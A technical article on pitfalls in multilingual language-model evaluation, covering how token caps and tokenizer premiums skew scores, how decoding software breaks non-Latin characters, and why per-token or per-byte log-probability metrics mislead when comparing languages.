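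Token premiums do not explain this in any simple way. In the main experiment all documents had the same number of tokens, so languages with high premiums had less text to search, which should have made the task easier. The ranking did not follow the premiums either. At the two longest lengths, Polish came first with 88% and English sixth with 83.9%, while Chinese, which has a low premium under current tokenizers, was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers use too little text in smaller languages when they train models to handle long inputs.

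A second version of the experiment used the same text for every model, because one Tamil document took 42,124 tokens under Gemini's tokenizer and 103,990 under Qwen's. The main conclusions held. But this version equalizes content only between models, not between languages, because each text was cut at a fixed number of tokens under cl100k_base, which splits Tamil very finely. A Tamil text of 128,000 tokens under that tokenizer took only 33,249 under a newer OpenAI one, so it must have contained much less than an English text of the same nominal length. Each language also had a different book, such as *Little Women* for English and *War and Peace* for Russian.

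An evaluator needs translations of the same long document to test whether a model handles it equally well in two languages. *MGAL* (2026) uses aligned United Nations documents in the organization's six official languages, with contexts up to 128,000 tokens. None of these languages has one of the highest premiums, so the benchmark cannot show how well models handle long documents in Shan or Amharic.

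### What an output cap does to accuracy

If ρ is the truncation rate, the share of answers that reach the cap before they are complete, then

accuracy = (1 − ρ) × accuracy of finished answers + ρ × accuracy of truncated answers

Suppose a model is equally able in two languages, and in both it gets 95% of its finished answers and 10% of its truncated answers right. If the cap truncates 5% of answers in one language and 40% in the other, the scores are 91% and 61%, a 30-point gap caused by the cap alone.

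Truncated answers can be much less accurate than finished ones. On GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that under a 512-token cap, 99.0% of finished answers were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones. Some of that difference probably arises because harder problems tend to need longer answers. The 31.8% also depended on software that recovered partial answers, and accuracy on truncated answers approached zero at lower caps.

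Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, separated the effect of the cap from the difficulty of the problems. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, the 250 problems of MGSM, which has human translations of GSM8K problems. They scored the same answers twice, once under an equal cap and once under that cap multiplied by the language's premium. The table shows the caps at which this made the most difference:

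| | German | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | 1.56 | 2.55 | 1.94 |
| Equal cap (tokens) | 192 | 256 | 128 |
| Correct under the equal cap | 16.1% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| Scaled cap (tokens) | 299 | 652 | 247 |
| Correct under the scaled cap | 50.3% | 45.1% | 23.7% |
| Gain from scaling a cap of 1,024 | 0.00 points | 0.15 points | 0.05 points |

They then generated 540,000 new answers under real caps, and the largest gains were nearly the same (34.7, 38.6 and 13.7 points).

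German gained almost as much as Thai, although it uses the Latin alphabet and has a modest premium. The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the cap falls where the model is just finishing its answers. If G(*t*) is the share of answers that are both correct and complete within *t* tokens, then for a cap *B* and a premium *r*,

gain from scaling the cap = G(*rB*) − G(*B*)

An evaluator can therefore run a test once with a long cap and calculate the results for any shorter cap. For the three languages in the table, the calculated results differed from those of the new answers by 0.65 points on average.

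A higher token limit helps little when a model fails for other reasons. Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 2.3 points in Thai, because 93% of its Thai answers never gave a result in the required form, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

A tight token cap can also reverse a comparison. With a cap of 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 8.1 points higher when it reasoned in Swahili than when it translated the problem into English first. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, it scored 23.3 points lower when it reasoned in Swahili. Translating first uses up tokens before the solution begins, so a tight cap penalizes the method that works better under a higher cap.

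### Reasoning budgets

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, not always in the language of the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied the s1 models, which learned to reason from 1,000 English examples. Given a question in Japanese or Thai, they reasoned mostly in English and quoted phrases from the question. Raising the reasoning budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens increased the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on the non-English MGSM problems by 9.4 points. For such a model, multiplying the budget by the token premium of the question's language would leave more room for reasoning than an English question gets, because most of the reasoning is in English either way.

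*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 25 questions from PISA, the international school assessment, in 43 languages. Across languages, the correlation between input length and output length was 0.95 for Claude but only 0.33 for GPT. A premium measured on the questions would therefore predict output length well for Claude but poorly for GPT. Claude also did some of its reasoning about Kazakh questions in Russian.

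*EfficientXLang* (2025) found that reasoning in another language can take fewer tokens than reasoning in English, because models reason more concisely in some languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that conciseness can offset a higher token count per word. Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, but a version of a Qwen model that had learned to reason in Greek used a median of 586 tokens, against 1,788 for the original, because the original's reasoning was so long. A Greek version of gpt-oss used more tokens than its terse original, 640 against 396. Evaluators therefore have to measure the length of the reasoning itself.

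The effect of stopping early also depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, with half its normal token budget, scored 17% when its reasoning was incomplete and 53% when it answered without written reasoning. Grok kept 80–90% accuracy with 30% of its budget. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that on MGSM, models could often answer correctly well before the answer appeared in their reasoning. On translated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with harder problems, accuracy usually stayed low until late in the reasoning.

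### Choosing a limit

The right limit depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Limit | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One generous cap | How well can the model do the task in each language? |
| Content-matched limit | How well does it do when every language has the same limited room for content? |
| Limit in characters or bytes | How do different models compare on the same text in one language? |
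| The product's own token limit | What does a user of each language get from the product? |

The simplest way to test ability is to raise the cap until scores stop rising in every language, even if some answers are still unfinished. In Goyal and Ray's test, 11.6% of the Swahili answers were longer than 1,024 tokens. Raising the cap to 4,096 still left most of those unfinished, and only two became correct. A high cap makes testing more expensive, and it may still be too low. Kim and colleagues allowed o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, 10,000 output tokens to list the ten most common words in a text, but it ran out on almost every item, in all languages.

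A content-matched limit is a base limit multiplied by the language's premium. With a base of 512 tokens, a language with a premium of 1.6 gets 819 tokens and one with a premium of 3 gets 1,536. A model's context window is fixed, so the evaluator has to shorten the texts instead. If the window holds 128,000 tokens and the highest premium is 8, no document should exceed 16,000 tokens in English, minus the space needed for the instructions and the answer. The evaluator can cut parallel documents at the same sentence and include the same number of examples in each language's prompt.

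The base limit has to be large enough, or matching can hide a real difference. Under an equal cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 41.6 points lower when it reasoned in Thai than when it translated the problem into English first. Scaling the Thai cap to 652 tokens reduced the gap to 2.7 points, but the 256-token cap was still truncating many of the answers that began with a translation. With 1,024 tokens for both methods, the gap was 40.8 points.

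FLORES premiums may also be poor estimates of how many tokens answers need. Qwen3-8B's reasoning was 2.04 times as long in Thai as in English, while the Thai premium was 2.55. For Swahili, the reasoning was 1.18 times as long and the premium was 1.94. These length ratios are also imperfect measures, since the answers differ in content and correctness. A trial run in each language is a useful check, but it can miss some truncation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) set a separate cap for each model and language after such a run. Qwen2.5-72B still reached the cap in 12% of its answers to harmful requests in Tamil, 20% in Telugu and 22% in Kannada, but never in English.

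If the prompt states the limit, changing the number can change the model's behaviour. Goyal and Ray kept the real cap at 2,048 tokens and varied only the number in the prompt. Qwen3-8B solved 63.2% of the Thai problems when the prompt gave a limit of 128 tokens and 58.1% when it gave 2,048. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving the number out of the prompt.

When reasoning and the answer share a token limit, long reasoning can leave no room for the answer. In *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Wang (2026) plan to test three reasoning budgets and reserve a fixed number of tokens for the answer. A fixed reserve works in their main experiment because the answers take the same form in every language. Answers written as sentences would need a reserve scaled by language.

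Limits in characters or bytes do not depend on the tokenizer, so every model gets the same text, but they let some languages express more than others. Shan has a byte premium of 3.94, so 2,000 bytes of Shan express about as much as 508 bytes of English. A limit in characters favours Chinese, whose characters each carry more meaning than a Latin letter.

Whatever the limit, an evaluator should report the truncation rate for each language. This is easy because the software that runs a model usually records why each answer stopped. *Less Data Less Tokens* (2025) recorded the share of answers that ended normally in its tests of mathematics and science questions in nine languages. As the Swahili answers illustrate, the truncation rate does not show how many points were lost to the limit, so it also helps to rerun a sample with a longer limit.

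The report should also state how truncated answers were scored. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are truncated and 57 of the other 60 are correct. Counting the truncated ones as wrong gives 57%, while leaving them out gives 95%. Kim and colleagues left out answers that ran out of tokens. They describe o3-mini-high as close to perfect on the easier version of the common-words task at 8,000 tokens, although it rarely finished an answer, so its score was presumably calculated from the few it did finish. Garg and colleagues had truncated answers judged like the rest. This avoids the problem, but a judge can mistake an unfinished answer for a refusal.

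### When an equal cap is the right test

Users face token limits and prices too. In 2023 Ahia and colleagues estimated that a Telugu speaker in India might pay five times as much as an English speaker in the United States for the same use of ChatGPT. An evaluation that gives Telugu five times as many tokens would measure a service that costs the Telugu speaker five times as much. Sapenov and Savelka found that models also tended to be less accurate in languages that cost more, with correlations of −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT. A test that removed this cost difference would miss part of what those users experience.

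This is a good argument for an equal cap when evaluating the product, provided that the cap is the one users face and not a default in the evaluation software. It does not justify treating the result as a measure of the model's ability in Telugu.

An evaluator can test a model under both the product's cap and a more generous one. Suppose the model scores 85% in English under either cap, but in Telugu it scores 55% under the product's cap and 75% under the generous one. Telugu speakers using the product then get a model that scores 30 points lower than it does in English. The provider could recover 20 of those points by raising the cap or by using a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for Telugu, but the other 10 points would remain even when the model has room to finish.

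## Finding broken characters before they are scored

A length limit can cut off an answer partway through a character, leaving an incomplete byte sequence at the end. Characters also break when the model generates an invalid byte sequence or when software decodes a character's tokens separately. In each case, a scorer can mark a correct answer as wrong, and the risk is highest in scripts whose characters the tokenizer splits.

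### Three ways to break one character

When bytes do not form a character, most decoding software inserts U+FFFD, the replacement character, which usually appears as a question mark in a black diamond (�). Some programs leave the bytes out instead, and others stop with an error.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tests its software for running language models with a toy model that always generates the same four bytes, each as its own token: E5, 97, A3 and 80. The first three form the Chinese character 嗣 ("heir"). The fourth can only continue a character, so it is invalid where it stands. Stopping the model at different points, or changing how the software groups the tokens, reproduces all three kinds of damage:

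| Cause | Bytes | Text with simple decoding | Text that Mozilla's test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software decodes each token separately | E5 / 97 / A3 | ��� | 嗣 |
| A limit stops the model after two tokens | E5 97 | � | (nothing) |
| The model generates an invalid byte | E5 97 A3 80 | 嗣� | 嗣� |

Better software can repair only the first kind, because the model generated exactly the right bytes only in that kind. In the second case, Mozilla's software drops the unfinished character without leaving a mark, so a search for U+FFFD would not find the damage.

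### What a broken character does to a score

Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a point only if it is identical to the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is अग्नि ("Agni"), and the software splits the model's answer partway through the bytes of the letter न and decodes the two pieces separately. The result is अग्��ि. A Hindi reader could probably guess the word, but the answer scores zero.

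Rules that extract an answer from a longer response can fail in the same way. A rule for Chinese exam questions might look for 答案是 ("the answer is") and take the letter after it. If the response reads 答�是B, the rule finds no answer, although the B is intact. Unaccented Latin letters and ordinary digits can't split, but the rule can extract them only if the words it looks for are also intact.

Some decoders also delete a letter next to a broken character. A report on WebKit Bugzilla (2021), the bug tracker for the engine of Apple's Safari browser, describes what happens when the letter A follows F0 9F, the first two bytes of an emoji. Firefox and Chromium 98 decoded this sequence as �A, earlier versions of Chromium as ��A, and WebKit as a single �. If the A had been a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, WebKit would have removed it before scoring.

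Tokens that contain only part of a character can also crash software. Firestone and colleagues tested SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a given grammar, on 100 prompts that each called for one emoji. The old version checked whole characters and crashed every time because it could not handle a token containing part of an emoji. A new version that checks bytes never crashed, and accuracy rose from 0% to 62%.

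### Why decoding in pieces goes wrong

Firestone and colleagues proved two results about tokenizers. The first is that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, a model using that vocabulary can generate invalid text, because it could output that token and stop. This applies to byte-fallback tokenizers as well as byte-level ones, since about half of the single-byte tokens in a byte-fallback vocabulary are invalid alone. The result shows only that invalid text is possible, and a well-trained model may hardly ever generate it.

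The second result is that decoding is not additive. For two runs of tokens *x* and *y*, decode(*xy*) can differ from decode(*x*) followed by decode(*y*). The first six tokens of the *Rigveda*'s opening word under cl100k_base are an example:

| Token | Decoded alone | Released by software that waits for complete characters |
|---|---|---|
| E0 A4 | � | nothing |
| 85 | � | अ |
| E0 A4 | � | nothing |
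| 97 | � | ग |
| E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | ् and � | nothing |
| A8 | � | ् and न |

Decoding all twelve tokens of the word separately turns its five letters into ten replacement characters and leaves only the four marks intact. The same faulty software would not damage the Serbian phrase that Firestone and colleagues ran through Qwen3's tokenizer, because no letter in it is split across tokens. A developer who tests only in English or Serbian can therefore miss the bug.

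This bug affected four widely used serving engines, the programs that run a model and return its output. They were Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference (TGI), vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang. A TGI user reported missing and garbled characters in 2023. With TGI's fix, the engine keeps all the tokens and releases new text only when that text ends in a complete character, as in the last column of the table. The other three projects later adopted much the same fix.

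The fix still loses text when generation stops too early. vLLM holds back any new text that ends in U+FFFD and builds the finished answer from the text it has released. If a limit stopped the model after the fifth token in the table, the answer would be अग. The vowel-suppressing sign would be missing even though the model had generated all three of its bytes, because it shares a token with the start of न.

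Network software can also split characters. A benchmarking program from vLLM crashed when a chunk of incoming data ended inside a character. Its developers replaced the decoder with one that stores the bytes of an incomplete character until the next chunk arrives. Such a split can affect any character of two or more bytes, including Cyrillic letters that the tokenizer keeps whole.

### How often a small model generates invalid text

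Moon and colleagues measured how a model learns to produce valid UTF-8. They trained a 355-million-parameter model on 80 billion tokens, 10% English and 30% each Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, so it often used byte fallback, which produced 56.1% of the Chinese tokens in its training text.

In one test, the model received only the first bytes of a character outside its vocabulary and had to continue. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, leveled off after 2.1 billion training tokens, while the validity of the output leveled off after 4.2 billion. When a sentence came before the character, validity leveled off first. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee valid output, but validity lagged only when the character had no context, which is unusual in real use.

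At the end of training, the model's scores without context were as follows:

| Characters | Partial-credit validity | Strict validity |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 96.21% | 50.47% |
| Uncommon | 95.57% | 32.48% |
| Rare | 95.26% | 30.24% |
| Never seen in training | 86.97% | 33.33% |

Strict validity requires the whole output to be valid. Partial-credit validity counts the bytes in complete characters and gives some credit for an unfinished character at the end. Suppose an eight-byte output contains two complete three-byte characters followed by the first two bytes of another. Its partial-credit score is (6 + 2 × 2/3) / 8, or 92%, but its strict score is zero.

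Much of the gap between the two columns probably comes from unfinished characters. The test allowed only a few tokens of output, so it must often have stopped the model in the middle of a character. On a third measure, which counts only the bytes in complete characters, the model scored 92.37% for common characters. A score that high would be unlikely if half of the outputs were mostly nonsense.

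Frequency also matters less than it appears from the table, because the model's main difficulty was with four-byte characters, a length it had hardly ever seen. Nearly all the characters in the last row take four bytes, while those in the other rows take three. When Moon and colleagues tested the model on unseen three-byte characters, it scored about as well as on common ones. Given only the first byte, it scored 48.2% on unseen three-byte characters and 0% on four-byte ones.

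Output can be valid UTF-8 and still contain the wrong character. Moon and colleagues ran trials with a sentence as context, in which the model produced the right character 60.30% of the time. They examined 51 failures in which the model had assigned a higher probability to the right bytes than to the ones it generated. These errors arose because the model chose the most probable token at each step, which does not always lead to the most probable character. In all 51 cases the wrong byte was a legal continuation, so a check for invalid UTF-8 would have found nothing.

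### Do large models have the same problem?

Moon and colleagues gave the same tests to ten open models with one to nine billion parameters. Strict validity ranged from 0.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 89.8% for the larger of two Qwen 3.5 models. Size did not explain the differences well, since Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored lower (33.9%) than Llama 3.2 with one billion (38.4%). No model produced the right character in more than 33.1% of trials.

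These figures are weak evidence about ordinary answers, because the prompts ended in the middle of a character, which a user's prompt never does, and the models had presumably seen few such inputs in training. The study's handling of the tokenizers is also open to some doubt, because Moon and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as using byte fallback and Gemma 3 as not using it, while Firestone and colleagues classify Llama 3 and Gemma 3 the other way round.

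Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on larger models in *One Byte, One Token*. They converted Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, into a version that reads and writes single bytes, so that every Chinese character takes three tokens. Both versions then copied 12,126 Chinese characters twice, in groups of twenty. Neither produced any invalid UTF-8. The original copied three characters wrongly, and the byte version copied one wrongly. The byte version's result is more informative because the original has whole-character tokens for nearly all Chinese characters and rarely has to assemble one from bytes.

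However, copying text is easier than writing it. Also, even with zero failures in 24,252 characters, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 8,000 characters (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), assuming failures are independent. At that rate, 12% of 1,000-character answers would contain at least one broken character.

The models in the copying test also chose the most probable token at every step. Many evaluations instead sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which gives a byte model several chances to go wrong within one character. When Zhang and colleagues sampled output from an earlier version of their model, it occasionally produced invalid sequences. It also produced valid but wrong symbols, such as a geometric shape in place of a multiplication sign.

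The team's most serious damage came from a software filter they had added to prevent invalid output. It was meant to ban any byte that could not come next, but it ran one token behind the model, so after the first byte of a character it banned every byte that could have continued it. The output was almost entirely replacement characters, without one complete Chinese character, and the team at first believed that the model had not learned how Chinese is encoded. Once they corrected the timing, the output was entirely valid, but they had to re-examine every score they had obtained with the filter.

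Serving software may also explain the problem described in *Critical UTF-8 Corruption Issue (Replacement Character �)*, an undated complaint on NVIDIA's developer forum. The complaint reports replacement characters in Chinese texts of about 1,500 characters when a model called Inkling ran on NVIDIA's serving system, but not when the same prompts went to the model's own service. Some characters came out correctly early in a text but broken later. Nobody had confirmed the cause.

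When a large model is tested in a major language, replacement characters are therefore more likely to come from the software than from the model. The evidence for this is mostly from Chinese. Zhang and colleagues also had the byte version copy one sentence in each of 22 languages, and it copied them all exactly, but one sentence per language is too small a test to rule out a rare fault. For scripts that tokenizers still split heavily, such as those of Shan and Amharic, evaluators have to count the replacement characters.

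### Five checks, in order

The evaluator should first join the bytes of the whole answer and decode them once. This requires saving the generated tokens as well as the text. Some hosted services return the bytes along with the log-probabilities. OpenAI's *using logprobs* guide describes a field that holds the UTF-8 bytes of each output token, and Microsoft's *ChatTokenLogProbabilityResult interface* page explains that the bytes of several tokens may need to be combined to produce the correct text. The readable form of each token is not a substitute for the bytes because it may not match the answer text. A forum post from the time of GPT-3, *Tokens are mangled for some non-English characters [resolved]*, describes an answer that looked fine as text but had raw byte codes in its token list in place of the German letter Ü.

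If a service returns only text, the evaluator can at least request complete answers instead of receiving them in pieces. Zhang and colleagues saw doubled Chinese characters in streamed output that did not appear when the software returned the same answer whole. These errors contained no replacement character, so only comparing the two outputs revealed them.

The second check is for text that looks right but has different code points from the reference answer. The letter ड़ in the Hindi word for "boy" can be one code point or two, and the Korean syllable 각 can be one or three. If the reference uses one form and the model uses the other, exact match fails even though no character is broken. Unicode normalization converts equivalent sequences to one standard form, usually NFC, which Zhang and colleagues applied before comparing copied sentences. The evaluator has to normalize both the model's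 answer and the reference.

A stronger form, NFKC, also turns the full-width digits common in Japanese and Chinese text into ordinary ones. But it turns 2⁵ into 25, so it is unsafe for mathematics. No form of normalization restores a broken character.

Next, the evaluator counts the damaged answers in each language. Counting replacement characters instead would be unreliable, because decoders insert different numbers of them for the same bytes, as the WebKit report illustrates. It is best to test the original bytes for valid UTF-8. Once a decoder has inserted U+FFFD, the text will pass the test, because U+FFFD is itself a valid character (bytes EF BF BD). Hugging Face's byte-fallback decoder makes this substitution automatically, according to the *Tokenizers documentation*. An evaluator who has only the decoded text can search for U+FFFD, but will miss any characters that the software dropped.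 The evaluator should also search the prompts and reference answers, because a model may have copied a replacement character from a damaged prompt.

The fourth check separates incomplete answers, which adding bytes at the end could make valid, from invalid ones, which it could not. vLLM's code uses a similar rule of thumb, in which a replacement character at the end may be an unfinished character, while one in the middle is probably the model's error. For most incomplete answers, the recorded reason for stopping shows whether the token limit cut the character off or the model ended the answer partway through it.

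Last, the evaluator redoes the affected items in a way that fits the cause. If the software decoded good tokens incorrectly, the evaluator can decode the saved tokens again without running the model. If a limit cut off the answer, the model has to run again with a higher one. If the model generated invalid bytes, the evaluator can draw several new samples to see whether the fault recurs.

Generating new answers only for damaged items can give the model a second chance in only some languages. Suppose 10% of the Hindi answers are damaged and marked wrong, none of the English ones are damaged, and the model gets half of the new answers right. The Hindi score rises by five points, some of which may come from better luck on the second attempt. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the same items in every language, and should report the scores from before and after the rerun.

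## Comparing log-probabilities across languages

An evaluator can test whether a model handles one language better than another by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a sentence and its translation. The model doesn't have to generate text, so this method avoids cut-off and garbled answers, and it also works for languages that have no question-answering benchmark. However, most studies divide the surprisal (negative log-probability) of a text by its number of tokens, bytes or characters. These counts depend on the script and often on the tokenizer, so dividing by them can make one language look easier than another.

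### Four scores from one total

Let *I* be the total surprisal, in bits, of a text with *n* tokens, *b* bytes and *c* characters (counted as code points). The usual metrics are:

- sentence-level NLL = *I*
- perplexity = 2^(*I* / *n*)
- bits per byte = *I* / *b*
- bits per character = *I* / *c*

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, another name for surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower is better on all four. Some papers use "NLL" for the average per token, which ranks languages exactly as perplexity does, so readers have to check each paper's formula.

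Suppose that a model predicts an invented sentence equally well in three languages, at a cost of 120 bits in each:

| | English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Bytes | 100 | 260 | 90 |
| Tokens | 25 | 100 | 35 |
| Sentence-level NLL (bits) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Bits per token | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Perplexity | 27.9 | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Bits per byte | 1.20 | 0.46 | 1.33 |
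| Bits per character | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.00 |

Hindi has the best perplexity and English the worst. Hindi also has the best bits per byte, but Chinese has the worst. English and Hindi tie on bits per character, while Chinese looks more than three times as hard. Only sentence-level NLL is the same for all three languages.

The size of the distortion follows from the premiums:

Hindi bits per byte / English bits per byte = (Hindi total / English total) / byte premium

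The byte premium here is 2.6, so the Hindi sentence's negative log-probability could be as high as 312 bits before its bits per byte exceeded the English figure. The limit for perplexity is even higher, at 480 bits, because the token premium is 4.

Mean reciprocal rank uses the order of the model's predictions instead of their probabilities. The correct token scores 1 if the model ranks it first and 1/4 if the model ranks it fourth. The metric averages these scores over all tokens, so higher is better. It still depends on the tokenizer, because each easily guessed piece of a split letter adds another high score to the average. A larger vocabulary also contains more wrong tokens that can rank above the right one.

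### An English model that looks best at Russian

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of these metrics, includes a striking case. It tested the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English, on FLORES sentences in four languages. The last row gives the model's accuracy on a separate grammar test, in which guessing scores 50%:

| | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 49.8 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
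| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Sentence-level NLL (converted to bits) | 143 | 401 | 359 | 362 |
| Grammar test | 97% | 54% | 43% | 50% |

Russian ranks first on perplexity and mean reciprocal rank, although the model does no better than guessing on Russian grammar. English is far ahead on sentence-level NLL.

From these figures, an average sentence works out to about 25 tokens in English and 111 in Russian. The Russian version takes 2.5 times as many bits but has more than four times as many tokens, so it averages fewer bits per token. GPT-2's tokenizer has few merges for Cyrillic, so it mostly cuts Russian words into letters or small fragments. Predicting the next letter is easier than predicting the next word, even for a model that has learned little more than which letters tend to follow one another.

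### Fifty models trained on the same content

The main experiment in *Apples to Apples?* compared 50 small models, each trained on one language. It covered ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes for each, from 8,192 to 81,920 entries. All the models learned from translations of the same texts, about 20 million words per language, so no language had an advantage in the amount or subject of its training text.

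If a metric measures how well a model predicts a language, its ranking should not simply follow the length of the text. These are the rank correlations on FLORES:

| Metric | Correlated with the number of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Sentence-level NLL | characters | −0.38 |
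| Sentence-level NLL | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence-level NLL | tokens | −0.19 |

The first four correlations are statistically significant and the last three are not. On each of the first four metrics, a language looks better when its text has more of the units that the metric averages over. Some correlation is expected when a score is divided by the unit count, but a correlation of −0.94 means that differences in that count almost completely outweigh differences in how well the models predict the text. Perplexity mostly ranked the models by vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies first, regardless of language.

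The evidence that sentence-level NLL is unbiased is weaker than the evidence that the other metrics are biased. With only ten languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a correlation of −0.38 does not rule out a moderate effect of text length.

The study also tested nine multilingual models, including BLOOM, an open model whose developers published the make-up of its training text. That text was 31.3% English and 18.3% Chinese, with hardly any Russian. Yet among English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, Russian ranked best on perplexity, and Chinese ranked worst on bits per byte and bits per character. Only sentence-level NLL ranked the four languages in order of their share of the training text. This is a coarse test, since there are only 24 ways to order four languages and more text need not always produce a better model. But perplexity clearly failed, because it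 ranked BLOOM best at a language that was barely present in the training text.

### Bits per English character and information parity

Two other metrics rescale sentence-level NLL without changing the order of the languages. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) proposed bits per English character in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* This metric divides each language's total surprisal by the number of characters in the English version. They argued that spelling alone can change bits per character. The Czech word *puč* and the German *Putsch* ("coup") end in the same sound, but Czech writes it with one letter and German with four. If each word has a surprisal of 12 bits, that is 4 bits per character in Czech and 2 in German.

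Researchers trained models on European Parliament debates in 21 languages. The models averaged 0.78 bits per French character and 0.85 bits per English character, which made French look easier. Dividing each language's total bits by the number of characters in the English text instead gave 0.92 for French and 0.85 for English. Using the English length as the divisor keeps the score from growing with the size of the test set, and the length of the text in any other language would work as well.

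Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis introduced in 2024, is the English total divided by the other language's total:

information parity = *I*(English) / *I*(other language)

A value of 1 means that both versions take the same number of bits, and 0.8 means that the other language takes 25% more bits than English. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) used this measure to compare models from Chinese and Western developers on an extended version of FLORES, with English as the reference because all the models were good at English.

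The ratio can also rise because a model has become worse at English. Suppose a model needs 120 bits for an English sentence and 150 for its Hindi translation, a parity of 0.8. After further training on Hindi, it needs 130 bits for the Hindi but 160 for the English. Parity is now 1.23, although the Hindi total has fallen by only 13%. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which adapted models to single languages, avoided this problem by always taking the English total from the same English model. In the example, that would give 120 / 130, or 0.92.

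A model can have high parity and still be bad at both languages. One that needs 240 bits for each version has the same parity as one that needs 120, so it is best to report the totals alongside the ratio.

### When a different wording changes the ranking

Most sentences have more than one good translation, and a model gives each a different probability. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) argues that this undermines comparisons between languages, because keeping the meaning the same does not cancel out differences in wording. In an example with invented perplexities, a Spanish sentence scores 20. Its English translation scores 22 as "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 as "Can you play chess", so the choice of translation determines which language looks easier to predict.

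They tested this on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two were independent translations, and the other two were paraphrases that differed from them as much as possible. For each sentence, they checked whether the English scored better than all four German versions or worse than all four. In 47% to 52% of cases, depending on the metric and model, the English score fell between the German scores, so the ranking depended on which German version they used.

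Averaging over the whole test set removed the inconsistency at first. For the models trained on one language, English averaged 2.27 bits per character and the four German sets ranged from 2.09 to 2.20. Poelman and de Lhoneux then rearranged the German versions so that the first set contained the easiest version of every sentence and the last set the hardest. The German averages now ranged from 1.82 to 2.44, with English in between. An evaluator would conclude that German is easier than English from the first set and harder from the last.

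This is a worst case for how far wording could move a result. To produce the easiest set by accident, translators would have to choose, about 2,000 times in a row, the wording that is easiest for the model to predict. Ordinary choices of wording make some sentences easier to predict and others harder, and these effects partly cancel out in an average.

*Apples to Apples?* repeated the experiment with sentence-level NLL and only the two independent translations. English required fewer bits than German with either translation. It also did so when the German set contained whichever translation of each sentence required fewer bits, and when it contained whichever required more. The study then drew fifteen random samples at each of several sizes. The rankings were unstable with up to 100 sentences and became stable at about 500.

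The study acknowledges that including paraphrases might have changed the ranking, but defends leaving them out because paraphrases often differ slightly in meaning. For instance, "Can you play chess?" might be a question about whether a board is available. This defense seems fair for a test set such as FLORES, whose translators were not trying to rephrase as much as possible.

However, the figure of 500 comes from a single pair of languages. If the gap between another pair were half as large, an evaluator would need about four times as many sentences to detect it equally reliably. A stable ranking may also be inaccurate. In the same test, bits per byte and bits per character gave consistent rankings that differed from those given by sentence-level NLL.

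### Do translations carry the same information?

A larger sample cannot correct for differences that are always in the same direction. When a translation takes more bits to encode than the original, either the model predicts that language less well or the translation contains more information, and Cotterell and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons why translators add or remove information, including helpfulness, carelessness and the conventions of the target language. English grammar, for example, almost always requires speakers to indicate whether a noun is singular or plural. Some other languages require speakers to indicate how they know what they are saying, such as from seeing it or hearing about it. A translator working from English into one of these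 languages has to add a detail that the original may not contain, and the model has to predict it.

Translations can also be wordy. Poelman and de Lhoneux found that French stood out for its poor scores on bits per English character and information parity, even though its average surprisal per token was lower than English's. They attribute this to long French translations in FLORES. An evaluator who looked only at the totals might conclude that the model was weak in French.

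In the parliamentary debates, each language's model learned from the same content, but the number of bits per English character ranged from 0.85 for English and Danish to 1.09 for Hungarian, or 28% more. Languages with many word endings tended to need more bits (a correlation of 0.59). When Cotterell and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared, and Finnish fell from 1.05 to 0.79, slightly below English at 0.83. The endings therefore account for much of the gap. This may be because they carry extra information, or because they are predictable but the models failed to learn them.

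No simple correction for grammar has proved reliable. When Mielke and colleagues extended the comparison to Bible translations in 62 languages, they could not reproduce the link between word endings and how hard a language's text is to predict. The number of distinct words in the text was a better predictor of that difficulty, and the text's length in characters also had some effect.

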